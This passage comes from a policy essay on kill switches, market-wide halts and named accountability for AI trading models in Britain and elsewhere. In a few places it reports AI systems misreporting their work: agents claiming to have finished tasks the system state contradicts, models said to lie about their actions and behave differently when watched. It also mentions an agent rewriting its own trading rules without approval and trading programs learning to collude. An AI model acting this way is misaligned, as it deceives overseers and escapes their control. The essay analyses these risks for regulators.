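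Suppose a fund places 200 small orders through three brokers to buy shares at 2% below the market price, where they probably won't trade. It then sends the kill switch a false report that the fund's position doesn't match its instructions. The switch blocks new orders within a tenth of a second, and two brokers confirm cancellations within a second. The third takes 40 seconds because its system cancels orders one at a time, a delay that testing only the model would not have revealed. In a real failure, the agent might have £2 million of orders waiting at that broker, and all of them could trade before the cancellations went through.

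Later drills can cover harder cases, such as a price feed that returns an invalid number, or a halt when the only person who can clear the program to restart is on holiday. Someone who didn't build the switch should plan the drills, since its builders will tend to test the failures they have thought of. Nandi and colleagues point out that FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, suggests keeping testing independent of code development.

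Passing a drill shows only that the switch works on an ordinary day with small orders. Cancellations may take much longer when an exchange is receiving millions of messages. Staff may also hesitate in a real crisis, when stopping the program could mean giving up a profit or admitting a large loss. An unannounced drill gives better evidence of how staff would react, although the firm should warn the exchange.

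Even if every firm's switch works, the market may still be in trouble if 50 firms trip theirs in the same minute, because all their offers to buy would disappear together.

### Rehearsing with many firms

The Bank of England already uses a system-wide exploratory scenario to learn how firms' reactions combine. It gave around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms the same hypothetical crisis, in which a geopolitical shock disrupted global markets for two weeks and a hedge fund defaulted (Bank of England, 2024). The firms worked out how the crisis would affect them and reported what they would do. The first round began in November 2023, and a second built on the behaviour that emerged in the first (Bank of England, *System-wide exploratory scenario*).

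The exercise exposed mistakes that no firm could have found alone. Many funds and other non-bank firms expected to raise extra cash by borrowing against gilts, but the banks generally wouldn't lend them more at the start of the crisis. In the market for sterling company bonds, firms wanted to sell much faster than others were willing to buy.

The same method could test a halt. Suppose that in the first round, 40 firms each say they would respond to a pause in share trading by selling £50 million of index futures, or £2 billion in total. Market makers say they would buy only £500 million. In the second round, the organisers tell the firms that futures prices would plunge, and the firms revise their plans. The designer would learn that the halt needs to cover futures too.

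The Bank stresses that the scenario in its exercise was hypothetical and that different starting positions would have led to different outcomes. The exercise also relied on firms to predict their own behaviour, and a risk manager may not know what a machine-learning model would do. For an exercise on AI trading, firms should run their production models on the scenario and submit the resulting orders. The results could still be out of date by publication, because the Bank's exercise took a year from the start of the first round to the final report, and firms might replace their models several times in a year.

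Breeden said at Sintra that AI makes exercises of this kind more important and should transform how the Bank runs them. MPs had already recommended stress tests specifically for AI. Breeden replied in her letter that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios so that its broader stress tests, including system-wide exercises, would cover a wide range of outcomes. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, but she didn't promise a separate exercise on AI trading.

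Firms and venues should also rehearse the halt by sending the message to stop, checking that every venue stops trading, and running the reopening auctions. A timed rehearsal before March 2020 could have revealed CME's one-minute delay in halting futures. A successful rehearsal would show that the message arrives and that people know their jobs, but not how traders would behave with their own money at risk.

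### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector checks for an AI malfunction once a minute. A trading year has 252 days of 390 minutes each, so the detector makes 98,280 checks a year. If 0.01% of them are false alarms, it causes about ten needless halts a year. By comparison, the US market-wide circuit breaker tripped on only five days between 1988 and March 2021.

Suppose also that a real malfunction happens once every five years and that the detector catches 95% of them. The detector causes 0.19 justified halts a year and 9.83 needless ones, so only about 2% of its halts are justified. Needless halts predominate even at an error rate of one in 10,000 because there are nearly half a million ordinary minutes for every real malfunction. For half of the halts to be justified, the detector could give no more than one false alarm in about 517,000 checks.

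False alarms would probably cluster on volatile days, so ten of them might disrupt only three or four days. But a needless halt could do the most harm on those days.

One solution is to require a second signal before stopping trading. Suppose the second signal confirms 1% of the first signal's false alarms and 90% of the real malfunctions it detects. Needless halts then fall to about one every ten years, and 64% of halts are justified, but the system misses 14.5% of real malfunctions instead of 5%.

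Requiring a second signal to confirm the first works only if the two go wrong for different reasons. A falling price and a shortage of buyers often appear together after genuine bad news. If the second signal wrongly confirms 30% of false alarms, there will be about three needless halts a year, and only 5% of halts will be justified.

The two signals must also agree before trading stops. Nandi and colleagues tried the opposite rule, letting any one of three detectors raise an alert. One detector alone caught every evasive schedule in the test, but wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. Adding the other two raised the number of wrongly flagged sessions to 23 and caught no more evasive schedules.

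The other solution is a milder first response. Suppose a needless halt costs the market £20 million and a needless slowdown costs £1 million. With a single signal, there are about 52 false alarms for every malfunction the detector catches. To be worthwhile, a response must therefore prevent at least 52 times as much harm in a real malfunction as it does in a false alarm:

| Response | Needless uses a year | Share of uses justified | Harm it must prevent each time it catches a malfunction |
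|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt, one signal | 9.8 | 2% | £1.03 billion |
| Slowdown, one signal | 9.8 | 2% | £52 million |
| Full halt, second signal confirms 1% of false alarms | 0.1 | 64% | £11.5 million |
| Full halt, second signal confirms 30% of false alarms | 2.9 | 5% | £345 million |

The costs are invented, but large changes to them would not alter the ranking. A full halt in response to a single signal is very hard to justify, though a slowdown might be reasonable.

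The two solutions also work well together if the first signal slows trading and the second stops it. In the earlier example of the misread bank loss, the price fell by a penny every two seconds. Waiting 30 seconds for confirmation would let it fall another 15 pence with trading at full speed, but only about three pence with trading slowed.

A designer would struggle to prove that the false alarm rate is low enough. Replaying one year of data without a false alarm suggests only that the true rate is probably below three a year. Showing by the same standard that needless halts come no more than once in ten years would take 30 years of data without a false alarm, and most of that data would come from before AI agents existed. I would start by running the detector for a year or two without letting it stop anything, and having someone investigate every alarm.

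## Naming a person accountable for each model

When a halt ends, someone at each firm has to decide whether its model may trade again. Requiring a named person to answer for every AI trading model would settle who decides. In Britain, this requirement would change the law less than the halt would. A senior manager already answers to the regulators for a firm's algorithmic trading overall, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) already expects banks to give each trading algorithm an owner. The requirement would mainly add owners at firms that the PRA doesn't supervise, such as hedge funds, and make each owner answer to the regulator as well as to the firm.

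### British senior managers answer for an activity

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to British banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since the end of 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager, such as the chief executive, and each has a written statement listing the parts of the business they are responsible for. In SS5/18, its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018) tells firms to identify which senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading and to record that responsibility in the manager's written statement.

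To hold a senior manager liable for a firm's breach, the regulator must also show that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Suppose a retrained model floods a venue with misleading orders. A manager who had insisted on independent testing, read the monitoring reports and made sure that someone could switch the model off might escape a penalty even if the regulator fined the firm. The manager would be in a much weaker position if they had never asked how the firm retrained its models.

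Some in the industry have complained that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand it, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

Several senior managers may share responsibility for one model. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys said the FCA's August 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls mattered to the senior managers accountable for trading, risk, technology and compliance. If a price feed fails and an agent then buys a million shares, each manager could argue that the problem began in someone else's area.

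### Certified staff approve each algorithm

The regime also covers less senior staff whose work could do serious harm. The firm itself decides whether they are fit for the job. The FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of its rulebook, says a firm should let employees perform these roles only if they hold a certificate.

One certified role comes close to making a person accountable for a single model. It covers anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one, or a combination of several. It also covers anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with regulations and venue rules, or who has significant responsibility for managing how that compliance is monitored.

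The FCA defines deployment broadly, to include moving an existing algorithm to a new venue and switching on one that hasn't yet sent an order. The definition covers algorithms the firm bought as well as those it built.

Some approvals need several signatures. If an analyst approves a model's statistics and a risk manager approves its limits, both count as approvers because they reviewed different aspects of the model. If the analyst's boss also signs off the statistics, only the boss counts as the approver of that part. But if the firm's procedures let the boss sign without a detailed review, both the analyst and the boss count, so the boss is still responsible.

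The person named as accountable for a model answers for a particular decision, such as approving it. Whoever approved a model in March may be working on another desk by September, and the person monitoring it may also be monitoring 100 others.

The definition also doesn't mention algorithms that amend themselves. AllPath, the agent that traded with simulated money, applied 56 changes to its own trading rules without a person approving each one. A British firm that ran such an agent with real money would probably need a certified person to approve every change, or to approve in advance a narrow range of changes the agent could make.

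These certified roles may be changed or removed. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) has a chapter on removing the Certification Regime. The algorithmic trading role was still in the FCA's rulebook in April 2026, but a firm would be wise to design a procedure that works without it.

### The PRA expects an owner for each algorithm

SS5/18 comes closest to meeting the demand for a named person accountable for each model. The PRA expects a firm to assign owners to an algorithm before approving it, and to make them accountable for its use and performance. The owners must ensure that the firm develops and tests the algorithm properly and uses it as intended. Trading, risk management and other control staff must each sign off the risks that concern them, and a team that didn't write the code must test it.

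The statement also asks firms to assign owners to their kill switches and each risk control. A firm's list of controls should show each control's current setting and who may change it. Someone reviewing such a list could have questioned Citigroup's outdated 15% price limit.

SS5/18 still falls short of the demand. It states the PRA's expectations, which are weaker than binding rules, and it covers only the banks and large investment firms that the PRA supervises. It lets an algorithm have more than one owner, so each owner might assume that another is watching it. Each firm also writes its own definition of "algorithm", which might leave out a language model that only passes suggestions to a fixed-rule program.

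A model's owner answers mainly to the firm. Regulators can sanction most financial staff for their own misconduct, such as acting without due care, but only a senior manager has the wider duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breaches.

The PRA's model risk principles, SS1/23, cover some models that a firm's definition of "algorithm" might miss. They apply regardless of the technology a model uses, so they can cover the forecasting model behind a trading program. The PRA expects a bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for how it manages model risk. But the principles apply only to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

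In her April letter to MPs, Breeden wrote that the PRA and chief risk officers had discussed how to apply these principles to AI. The topics included how to explain a model's output, who should independently validate the model and how to monitor it in use. The Bank intended to build on the principles during 2026.

### The United States, the EU, Singapore and India

In the United States, the chief executive of a broker with direct market access must certify each year that the broker's controls comply with Rule 15c3-5, so one person answers for the whole firm's controls. FINRA's Rule 3110 also requires a broker to put a registered supervisor in charge of each type of business.

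FINRA's Rule 1220 comes closer to making a person accountable for each model. Anyone primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares must register as a securities trader, which involves passing an exam. So must anyone who supervises that work day to day. Registration shows that the person is qualified, but the broker doesn't have to name who is accountable for a particular algorithm once it is running. FINRA's rules also don't bind a hedge fund that trades through a broker.

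American banks have separate guidance on model risk. According to *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026), three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The new guidance therefore doesn't cover a bank's trading agent built on a language model, though it may cover older kinds of machine-learning forecast. It isn't binding, and the regulators have promised only to request information about how banks use AI. They still expect each bank to apply its own risk controls to whatever the guidance leaves out.

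EU law requires a person designated by senior management to authorise every deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. The British version of Regulation 2017/589 contains the same rule, in the chapter *Resilience of trading systems*. The British rule applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, including those the PRA doesn't supervise. The designated person's duty may end once the algorithm is running, as with the FCA's certified role. An EU directive that member states had to apply from January 2026 also requires banks to have a written statement of each senior manager's duties, much like the one required in Britain.

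Since 2021, Singapore's central bank has had guidelines on individual accountability that ask financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for each core function, rather than for each model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the central bank considers them when it assesses a firm. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would have firms keep an inventory of their AI systems and make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing them.

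India focuses on the firm. In 2025 its securities regulator changed its rules to make the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, including tools they buy. In June 2025 it also proposed that firms designate senior managers with suitable technical knowledge to oversee their models. Indian exchanges give identifiers to private investors' algorithms, but these don't name a person accountable for the algorithm.

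| | Who answers for the firm's controls or conduct | Who answers for the activity | Who answers for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The firm and its senior managers | A senior manager | A certified person for each approval, and an owner at PRA-supervised firms |
| United States | The broker's chief executive, who certifies the controls | A registered supervisor | No one by law, though designers of share-trading algorithms must register |
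| European Union | The firm's management body | A senior manager, at banks | A designated person for each deployment or substantial update |
| Singapore | The board and senior management | A senior manager, under guidelines | No one under the 2021 guidelines |
| India | The regulated firm | A senior manager, under a 2025 proposal | No one by law |

None of the five requires every trading firm to name one person who is accountable to the regulator for a model throughout its use.

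### What MPs asked for and what the regulators published

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, criticised Britain's reliance on general rules. The committee concluded that the FCA and PRA weren't doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI to meet their existing duties under the regime. The committee did not call for each model to have an owner.

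The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied in April. Wiles (2026) reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that all three rejected the charge that they were waiting to see what happened. The FCA maintained that its rules on conduct, governance and controls already covered AI. It also pointed to a 2024 update explaining how the senior managers regime applies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

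MPs had also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would put the services they supply to finance under the regulators' direct oversight. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026. Designation matters for accountability because a model's owner has little influence over a supplier that serves hundreds of firms.

The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and testing schemes. Governance and accountability is one of three areas it covers, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reported on 20 October that the FCA had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

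David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples can help a manager recognise bad practice, but a manager can't tell from them how much checking is enough. Someone whose desk runs 40 models still has to guess whether a monthly report on each would count as reasonable steps.

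On 24 November the FCA followed this with expectations specifically for agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A fund that rents its agent therefore can't pass its duties to the supplier.

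The Financial Stability Board, chaired by Andrew Bailey, coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. On 10 June 2026 it began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, as Breeden noted at Sintra. The 12 practices are recommendations to financial firms, and the board cannot enforce them. They could lead to similar expectations in many countries, but a trader or manager would face a penalty only under national rules.

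### Listing the models and deciding what counts as one

A firm that wants an owner for every model first needs a complete list of its production models. If it asks each desk for a list, it will miss the models that people have forgotten. It is safer to start with every program that sends orders to a broker or venue and trace where its buy and sell decisions come from. If the records show orders from 212 algorithms and the list has only 200, the firm should block the other 12 until someone claims them.

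For each algorithm, the PRA expects the list to include:

- a short description, a unique identifier and a link to the full documentation
- its status, and the dates when the firm approved or retired it
- the regions, assets, desks and portfolios it may trade for
- any restrictions the firm placed on it
- its owner or owners

A learned model also needs entries for the version in use, the supplier, the date it was last trained, the data feeds it reads and the programs that act on its output.

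The firm must then decide what counts as one model. A workable rule is to count whatever the firm tests, approves and switches off as a unit. For an agent built on a supplier's language model, the unit would include the version of the language model, the firm's instructions to it, its data feeds and the software it can use. Two desks that give the same language model different instructions would therefore have two models and two owners. The list should still show that both depend on the same supplier, so that the firm can find both if the language model fails.

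Retraining makes it harder to name a person accountable for each model. SS5/18 treats any variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm that needs its own testing and approval. Under a literal reading, a model that retrains every night would count as about 250 new algorithms a year. The firm could instead keep the same entry and owner while the model stays close to the last approved version, and require a full approval once it differs too much from that version.

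To measure this, the firm could run each new version on the same 1,000 past market situations and count how many decisions change. Suppose its limit is 5%, and each weekly retraining changes 20 different decisions. After three weeks, the model differs from the last approved version on 6% of decisions and needs a new approval. If the firm compared each version only with the previous week's, it would find a 2% change each time, and the model would never reach the limit. Comparing with the last approved version also deals with the PRA's concern that a firm might split a large change into small ones to avoid a rigorous review.

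Some changes should need approval whatever the test shows, because they could cause losses that a test on past situations would not reveal. These include a new supplier, a new type of asset or permission to place larger orders.

### Giving the owner and deputy power to stop it

Each model needs one person, not a committee, as its owner. The owner should know the strategy well enough to recognise odd behaviour, which usually means someone on the trading desk. A deputy with the same access should be at work when the owner is away. If a model trades around the clock, the firm also has to name someone for each night shift.

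The owner needs written authority to stop the model without asking anyone, and working access to the kill switch. Restarting should be harder. The PRA expects the firm's kill switch procedure to show clearly who may restart trading. A sensible rule would require the owner and someone from risk management to agree, so that an owner whose bonus depends on the model's profits could not restart it alone.

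The procedure should also state which signals require the owner to act and who notifies the regulator. Duffus and May cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals in which about 72% said they felt least prepared for either kill switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. Their employer, Wolters Kluwer, ran the survey and sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the result.

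Duffus and May also point out that a kill switch offers no real protection if managers won't use it because essential work would stop. For a market maker, the fallback could be the simple fixed-rule program suggested earlier for reopening auctions. The owner should test the fallback along with the switch.

If the firm rents the model, the contract must give the owner enough control to do the job. Duffus and May suggest terms requiring the supplier to report incidents promptly, announce changes to the model and let the bank see how the model works and what data it uses. A small fund may struggle to get these terms from a large AI company, but the fund can still run its own gate between the model and the market, so it can stop trading without the supplier's help.

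### Recording changes and handing over

Every change should leave a record of what changed, why, which tests the new version passed, who approved it and when it went live. Software can fill in most of this automatically. Changes to instructions, data feeds and limits should be recorded too, because they can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. Small, frequent changes are the easiest to leave out, but without a record of them an owner can't tell which of last week's 15 changes caused today's odd orders.

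Firms need to plan handovers because traders who resign often lose access to the firm's systems the same day. In that case, the deputy should become the owner immediately, and the firm should then appoint a new deputy. For a planned move, the old and new owners could review the model's limits, known faults, recent changes and open positions together. The new owner should trip the kill switch in a drill during the first week to check that the firm has given them the access they need.

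A model should stop trading on the day its last owner leaves unless someone else accepts responsibility for it. A firm can enforce this with software by having the gate reject orders from any model whose owner is no longer on the staff list.

### A firm with 200 models and five desks

Suppose a firm runs 200 models, 40 on each of five desks. It could make one senior manager per desk accountable for all 40, or assign each model an individual owner. In the second case, 50 people would each own four models and act as deputy for four of a colleague's.

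If reading reports and checking changes takes three hours a month for each model, the work takes 600 hours a month in either case. An owner would spend only 12 hours a month on it, while a desk manager would spend 120, or three-quarters of a 160-hour working month. The manager would have little time left to run the desk and would probably skim the reports.

| | One senior manager per desk | One owner per model |
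|---|---|---|
| People who answer for models | 5 | 50 |
| Models for each person | 40 | 4 |
| Time each person needs a month | 120 hours | 12 hours |
| Departures a year, if 15% leave | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Models that change hands a year | 30 | 30 |
| People needed to stop a whole desk | 1 | 10 |

The expected number of models that change hands is the same either way, but a desk manager leaves about once every 16 months and passes on 40 models at once. Departures among owners are ten times as frequent, but each involves only four models, which the owner's deputy already knows.

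Relying on individual owners works less well when many models fail together. Suppose 60 of the 200 models, 12 on each desk, use the same supplier's language model, and the supplier sends out a faulty update. To stop all 60, the firm would need to reach five desk managers or at least 15 owners. If it can reach each person or their deputy 99% of the time, and absences are unrelated, it has a 95% chance of reaching all five managers and an 86% chance of reaching all 15 owners. If one person had the power to stop all 60 models, the firm could reach that person or their deputy 99% of the time.

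The firm can get most of the benefits of both arrangements by combining them:

| Person | Number | Answers for | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | 50 | Four models | Those four |
| Desk head | 5 | How the desk uses its models | All 40 on the desk |
| Owner of the supplier relationship | 1 | Changes to the shared language model | The 60 models that use it |
| Senior manager for algorithmic trading | 1 | The activity as a whole | All 200 |

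In Britain, the five desk heads would usually be certified staff, even if the firm calls them senior managers. The FCA gives the head of a proprietary trading unit as an example of a certified management role. The regulator would still look first to the person whose statement of responsibilities includes algorithmic trading. That person can't review 200 models but can check that each has an owner, that the owners have tested their switches, and that the list of models matches the orders leaving the firm.

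The people listed in the table may disagree about whether to stop a model. An owner may want to keep trading through what looks like a brief fault, while the desk head wants to stop. Any one of them should be able to stop the model, and the others should have to follow the full restart procedure to turn it back on.

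## Whether naming a person makes AI trading safer

Naming an owner probably makes a firm test a model more carefully and stop it sooner when it fails. It helps much less when many sound models sell at once, because no owner has done anything wrong. Even the first claim rests on thin evidence, much of it firms' own opinions, and the enforcement cases reveal little about models that learn.

### Why a name might help

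Answering questions after her Sintra speech, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, saying the models lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She added that, for regulators, a human had to take responsibility for the model, now財經 reported. If a firm can't trust what a model reports about its own actions, and a regulator can't fine the model, someone else has to answer for what it does.

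Seers of Reuters saw the speech as a possible change of course, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Other officials had also stressed accountability. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board put overall accountability ahead of having a human in the loop.

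Hall had already warned trading desks in his 2024 speech that if an algorithm did harm or broke the rules, "the trading manager will be held responsible". Managers often understand a complex model through a simpler description of it. Suppose a manager believes that a model buys shares that are cheap compared with similar ones, and this description fits 98% of its trades. If a large loss comes from the other 2%, the manager can't plead that the model departed from the description. Hall reasoned that the manager chose the complex model over a simpler one and is therefore responsible for the difference. A manager who wants to avoid that risk can use deep learning to find trading signals and then build them into a more predictable program. Hall understood that firms were already doing this.

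Responsibility of this kind can change whether anyone tests a model properly. Suppose a thorough test costs £50,000 and cuts the chance that a new model loses £10 million from 2% to 1%. The test saves the firm £100,000 on average, so the firm should run it. But a trader who gets 10% of the desk's profit as a bonus loses £5,000 by running it. A failure would wipe out the trader's £200,000 bonus, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth only £2,000 to the trader. The trader therefore skips the test.

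Now suppose the trader is the model's named owner and would lose a career worth £1 million if a regulator punished them for not testing it. If regulators punish half of such failures, the test is worth another £5,000 to the trader, or £7,000 in all, so the trader runs it. If they punish fewer than 30%, the trader is again better off skipping it. Naming an owner therefore does little unless the regulator or the firm follows up on failures often enough for the owner to care.

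If no one is named as responsible, people can also blame one another. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose report led to the senior managers regime, concluded that top bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. AI gives people something else to blame. Fortune (2026) argued that talk of models that "escape" or "go rogue" is convenient for technology companies, because the public holds people less responsible if it believes that agents act on their own.

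An owner with clear authority may also stop a faulty program sooner than Knight Capital's staff did.

### Supervising decisions that take a millisecond

A model may make thousands of decisions before its owner can read one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents would do unforeseen things more and more often, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the problem. The agent's own reports may not help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes several cases in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. It seems unfair, and perhaps pointless, to punish someone for a decision they could neither predict nor see.

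But owners also make slower decisions. They choose the tests, the data feeds and the limits, and they decide whether to release the model. An owner who caps a model's holding of a share at £500,000 can't predict which orders it will send, but knows that a 10% fall in the price would cost no more than £50,000. An owner who has read about agents misreporting their work can check the model's position against the venue's records. On this view, the owner is accountable for the preparation and leaves the individual trades to the model.

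Naming a responsible person works less well when an AI causes harm while trading within its limits. Two programs that learn to compete less hard, as in the simulations Hall described, might never send an unusual order, and their owners might never find out. A regulator could ban models whose faults their owners can't test for. That is close to Hall's view of complexity, but taken literally it would rule out many learned models. If the regulator instead accepted that an owner who ran the best available tests had done enough, nobody would be held responsible for the collusion.

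### Blame without control

The person nearest to a machine often gets the blame for what the machine does. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it.

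One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with less practice and then disconnected when flying by hand was especially difficult.

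The named owner of a trading model could end up in a similar position. Suppose a supplier updates a rented model overnight. The owner asks to keep the old version until someone has tested the new one, but the desk head refuses because the old one earns less. The new version loses £5 million, and the firm dismisses the owner. The next owner will work with a desk head who has the same reasons to rush and a supplier on the same contract, so the dismissal has not made the market safer.

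The usual reply is that the reasonable-steps test in British law guards against this, and an owner who put the request in writing would have a good defence. That defence would protect the owner from the regulator but not from their employer.

A better protection is to choose the right owner. If the named owner couldn't have refused to release the model, or can't switch it off immediately without asking permission, the firm should name someone more senior. Assigning blame also has to lead to fixing the causes. If Citigroup had only dismissed the trader who mistyped the order, its London desk would still have had no hard block on the total value of an order.

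### Owners who stop too soon or too late

A frightened owner may stop a model that is working properly. Suppose an alert goes off on a market maker's model. A needless stop costs the firm £100,000 in lost profit, and leaving a faulty model running costs it £2 million. The firm loses less on average by stopping the model if the chance of a fault is above about 5%.

The owner faces different costs. A needless stop costs the owner perhaps £1,000 in bonus, while failing to stop a faulty model could cost £200,000 in fines and lost earnings. The owner will therefore want to stop the model whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. Each stop withdraws offers to buy, and on a volatile day many owners might stop their models at the same time.

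Fear can also delay a stop. Suppose every stop leads to an inquiry that costs the owner the equivalent of £20,000 in time and reputation, even if the stop was right. The owner will wait until the chance of a fault reaches 10%, twice the level at which the firm would want to act.

A firm can remove most of the reason to wait by promising not to penalise stops made in good faith, and it can reduce the reason to stop at every alert by judging failures by what the owner knew at the time. Regulators would have to take the same approach, because a firm can't promise leniency on their behalf.

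Repairs raise a similar problem, because an owner who approves a repair becomes responsible for the new version and may feel safer leaving a known fault alone. The firm should therefore hold owners responsible for repairs they postponed as well as changes they approved.

### Many sound models have no single owner

If a hundred funds' models all sell on the same accurate headline, a regulator may find no breach. Each owner can show that they tested the model and that the price would have fallen almost as far without their fund's sales.

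Naming owners could even make models more alike. After a crash, few people will criticise an owner for renting the same model as everyone else and using the loss limits that an industry guide recommended, so owners have a reason to avoid unusual models that they would have to defend alone. Nobody has measured this effect in trading, but it would reduce the variety of opinion that Hall thought markets need.

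Supporters of named accountability can reply that it at least gives the regulator someone to call. In a fast-moving crisis, the FCA could ask 100 owners which language model they use and whether they have installed the latest update. Owners could also submit their models for the Bank's system-wide exercises. But they can't see other firms' positions, so they can't reasonably answer for the combined total. Hall gave the job of watching the whole system to the Financial Policy Committee. The critics are largely right on this point, and naming owners is no substitute for a market-wide halt or another measure that acts on all firms together.

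### Suppliers may escape

Renting a model doesn't pass a firm's duties to the supplier. If a supplier sends a faulty update to 60 funds, the accountable owner at each fund may have to explain the failure to the regulator, while the supplier has to explain it only to its customers.

In April, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct regulatory oversight before the end of 2026, Insurance Journal reported.

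The owner can still choose another supplier, insist on notice of changes, or keep the new version from trading until the firm has tested it. A penalty over a failed computer migration at the British bank TSB shows how thoroughly the PRA expects a senior manager to check suppliers.

### TSB's technology chief answered for a supplier

In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and would run it, with the help of dozens of subcontractors. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately had problems, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and it paid customers £32.7 million in compensation.

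In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the migration. According to its final notice, he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed its arrangement with SABIS. TSB had not properly reassessed during the project whether SABIS could do the job. Shortly before the migration, SABIS confirmed that it was ready, but part of the confirmation described what it expected to happen rather than what it had done. Abarca did not get enough further assurance from SABIS.

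The PRA faulted Abarca for accepting a supplier's assurance without enough evidence. A person can avoid that kind of mistake, because doing so doesn't require checking millions of transactions as they happen. The person responsible for a rented trading model could easily make the same mistake.

The penalty's deterrent effect on others is less clear. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling, and the bank's fine was about 600 times as large. The decision also came five years after the failure. Public criticism and the effect on his career may have mattered more than the fine.

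The case also gives some support to each side of the argument about crumple zones. Abarca was responsible for the bank's technology and could demand better evidence, so he was not a powerless operator. But the board and other executives also took part in the decision to go ahead, and one manager's fine doesn't show that the regulators placed responsibility where it did the most good. The failure did not involve trading or machine learning, so the case shows only how a regulator might reason about a faulty model.

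### Two Sigma left a known weakness open for years

Two Sigma, an American investment firm, is a closer match because the problem was in live trading models. By March 2019, its employees had found weaknesses in some of the models that could reduce clients' returns. The firm waited until August 2023 to fix them, according to the SEC.

According to the SEC's order of January 2025, staff at Two Sigma could change settings in live models without approval. One employee did so in more than a dozen models, altering settings that kept each model's forecasts different from the others', and the firm made investments that it wouldn't otherwise have made. Some funds gained and others lost. Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of the SEC's rule protecting whistleblowers.

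The SEC brought the case against the firm, not the managers who had left the weakness open. Prosecutors then charged the employee, Wu, in a September 2025 indictment with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries a sentence of up to 20 years. The indictment alleges that when Two Sigma found out about his unauthorised changes, he made more to hide them, according to the law firm Foley.

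This case best supports naming people. Employees knew about the weakness for more than four years, and the firm did not fix it. If one manager had been personally responsible for access to live models, they would have had a strong reason to act in 2019. Fraud law is a poor substitute because it applies to people who deceive their employer, and a manager who ignores a warning may face no charge.

Naming an owner for each model would not have been enough at Two Sigma, because Wu worked on the models he changed and might well have been their named owner. A firm also needs someone else to own the control over who can change a live model. The PRA already expects British banks to give each risk control an owner, and the Two Sigma case suggests that this owner should not be someone whose pay depends on the model's profits.

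### Whether the British regime changed conduct

The most direct evidence comes from the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (December 2020), which drew on interviews and a survey of firms. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The firms were describing their own conduct to the regulator that supervises them, and few would tell it that its rules had achieved nothing. The survey had no comparison group, and banks had also gone through a financial crisis, large fines and several other reforms, any of which could have changed how managers behaved.

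The FCA carried out a smaller review in 2019, based on interviews at a range of banks. Senior managers said they were clearer about their responsibilities and had taken steps to show it. But firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. A manager at such a firm might keep excellent records of responsibilities but not recognise the behaviour the rules are meant to prevent.

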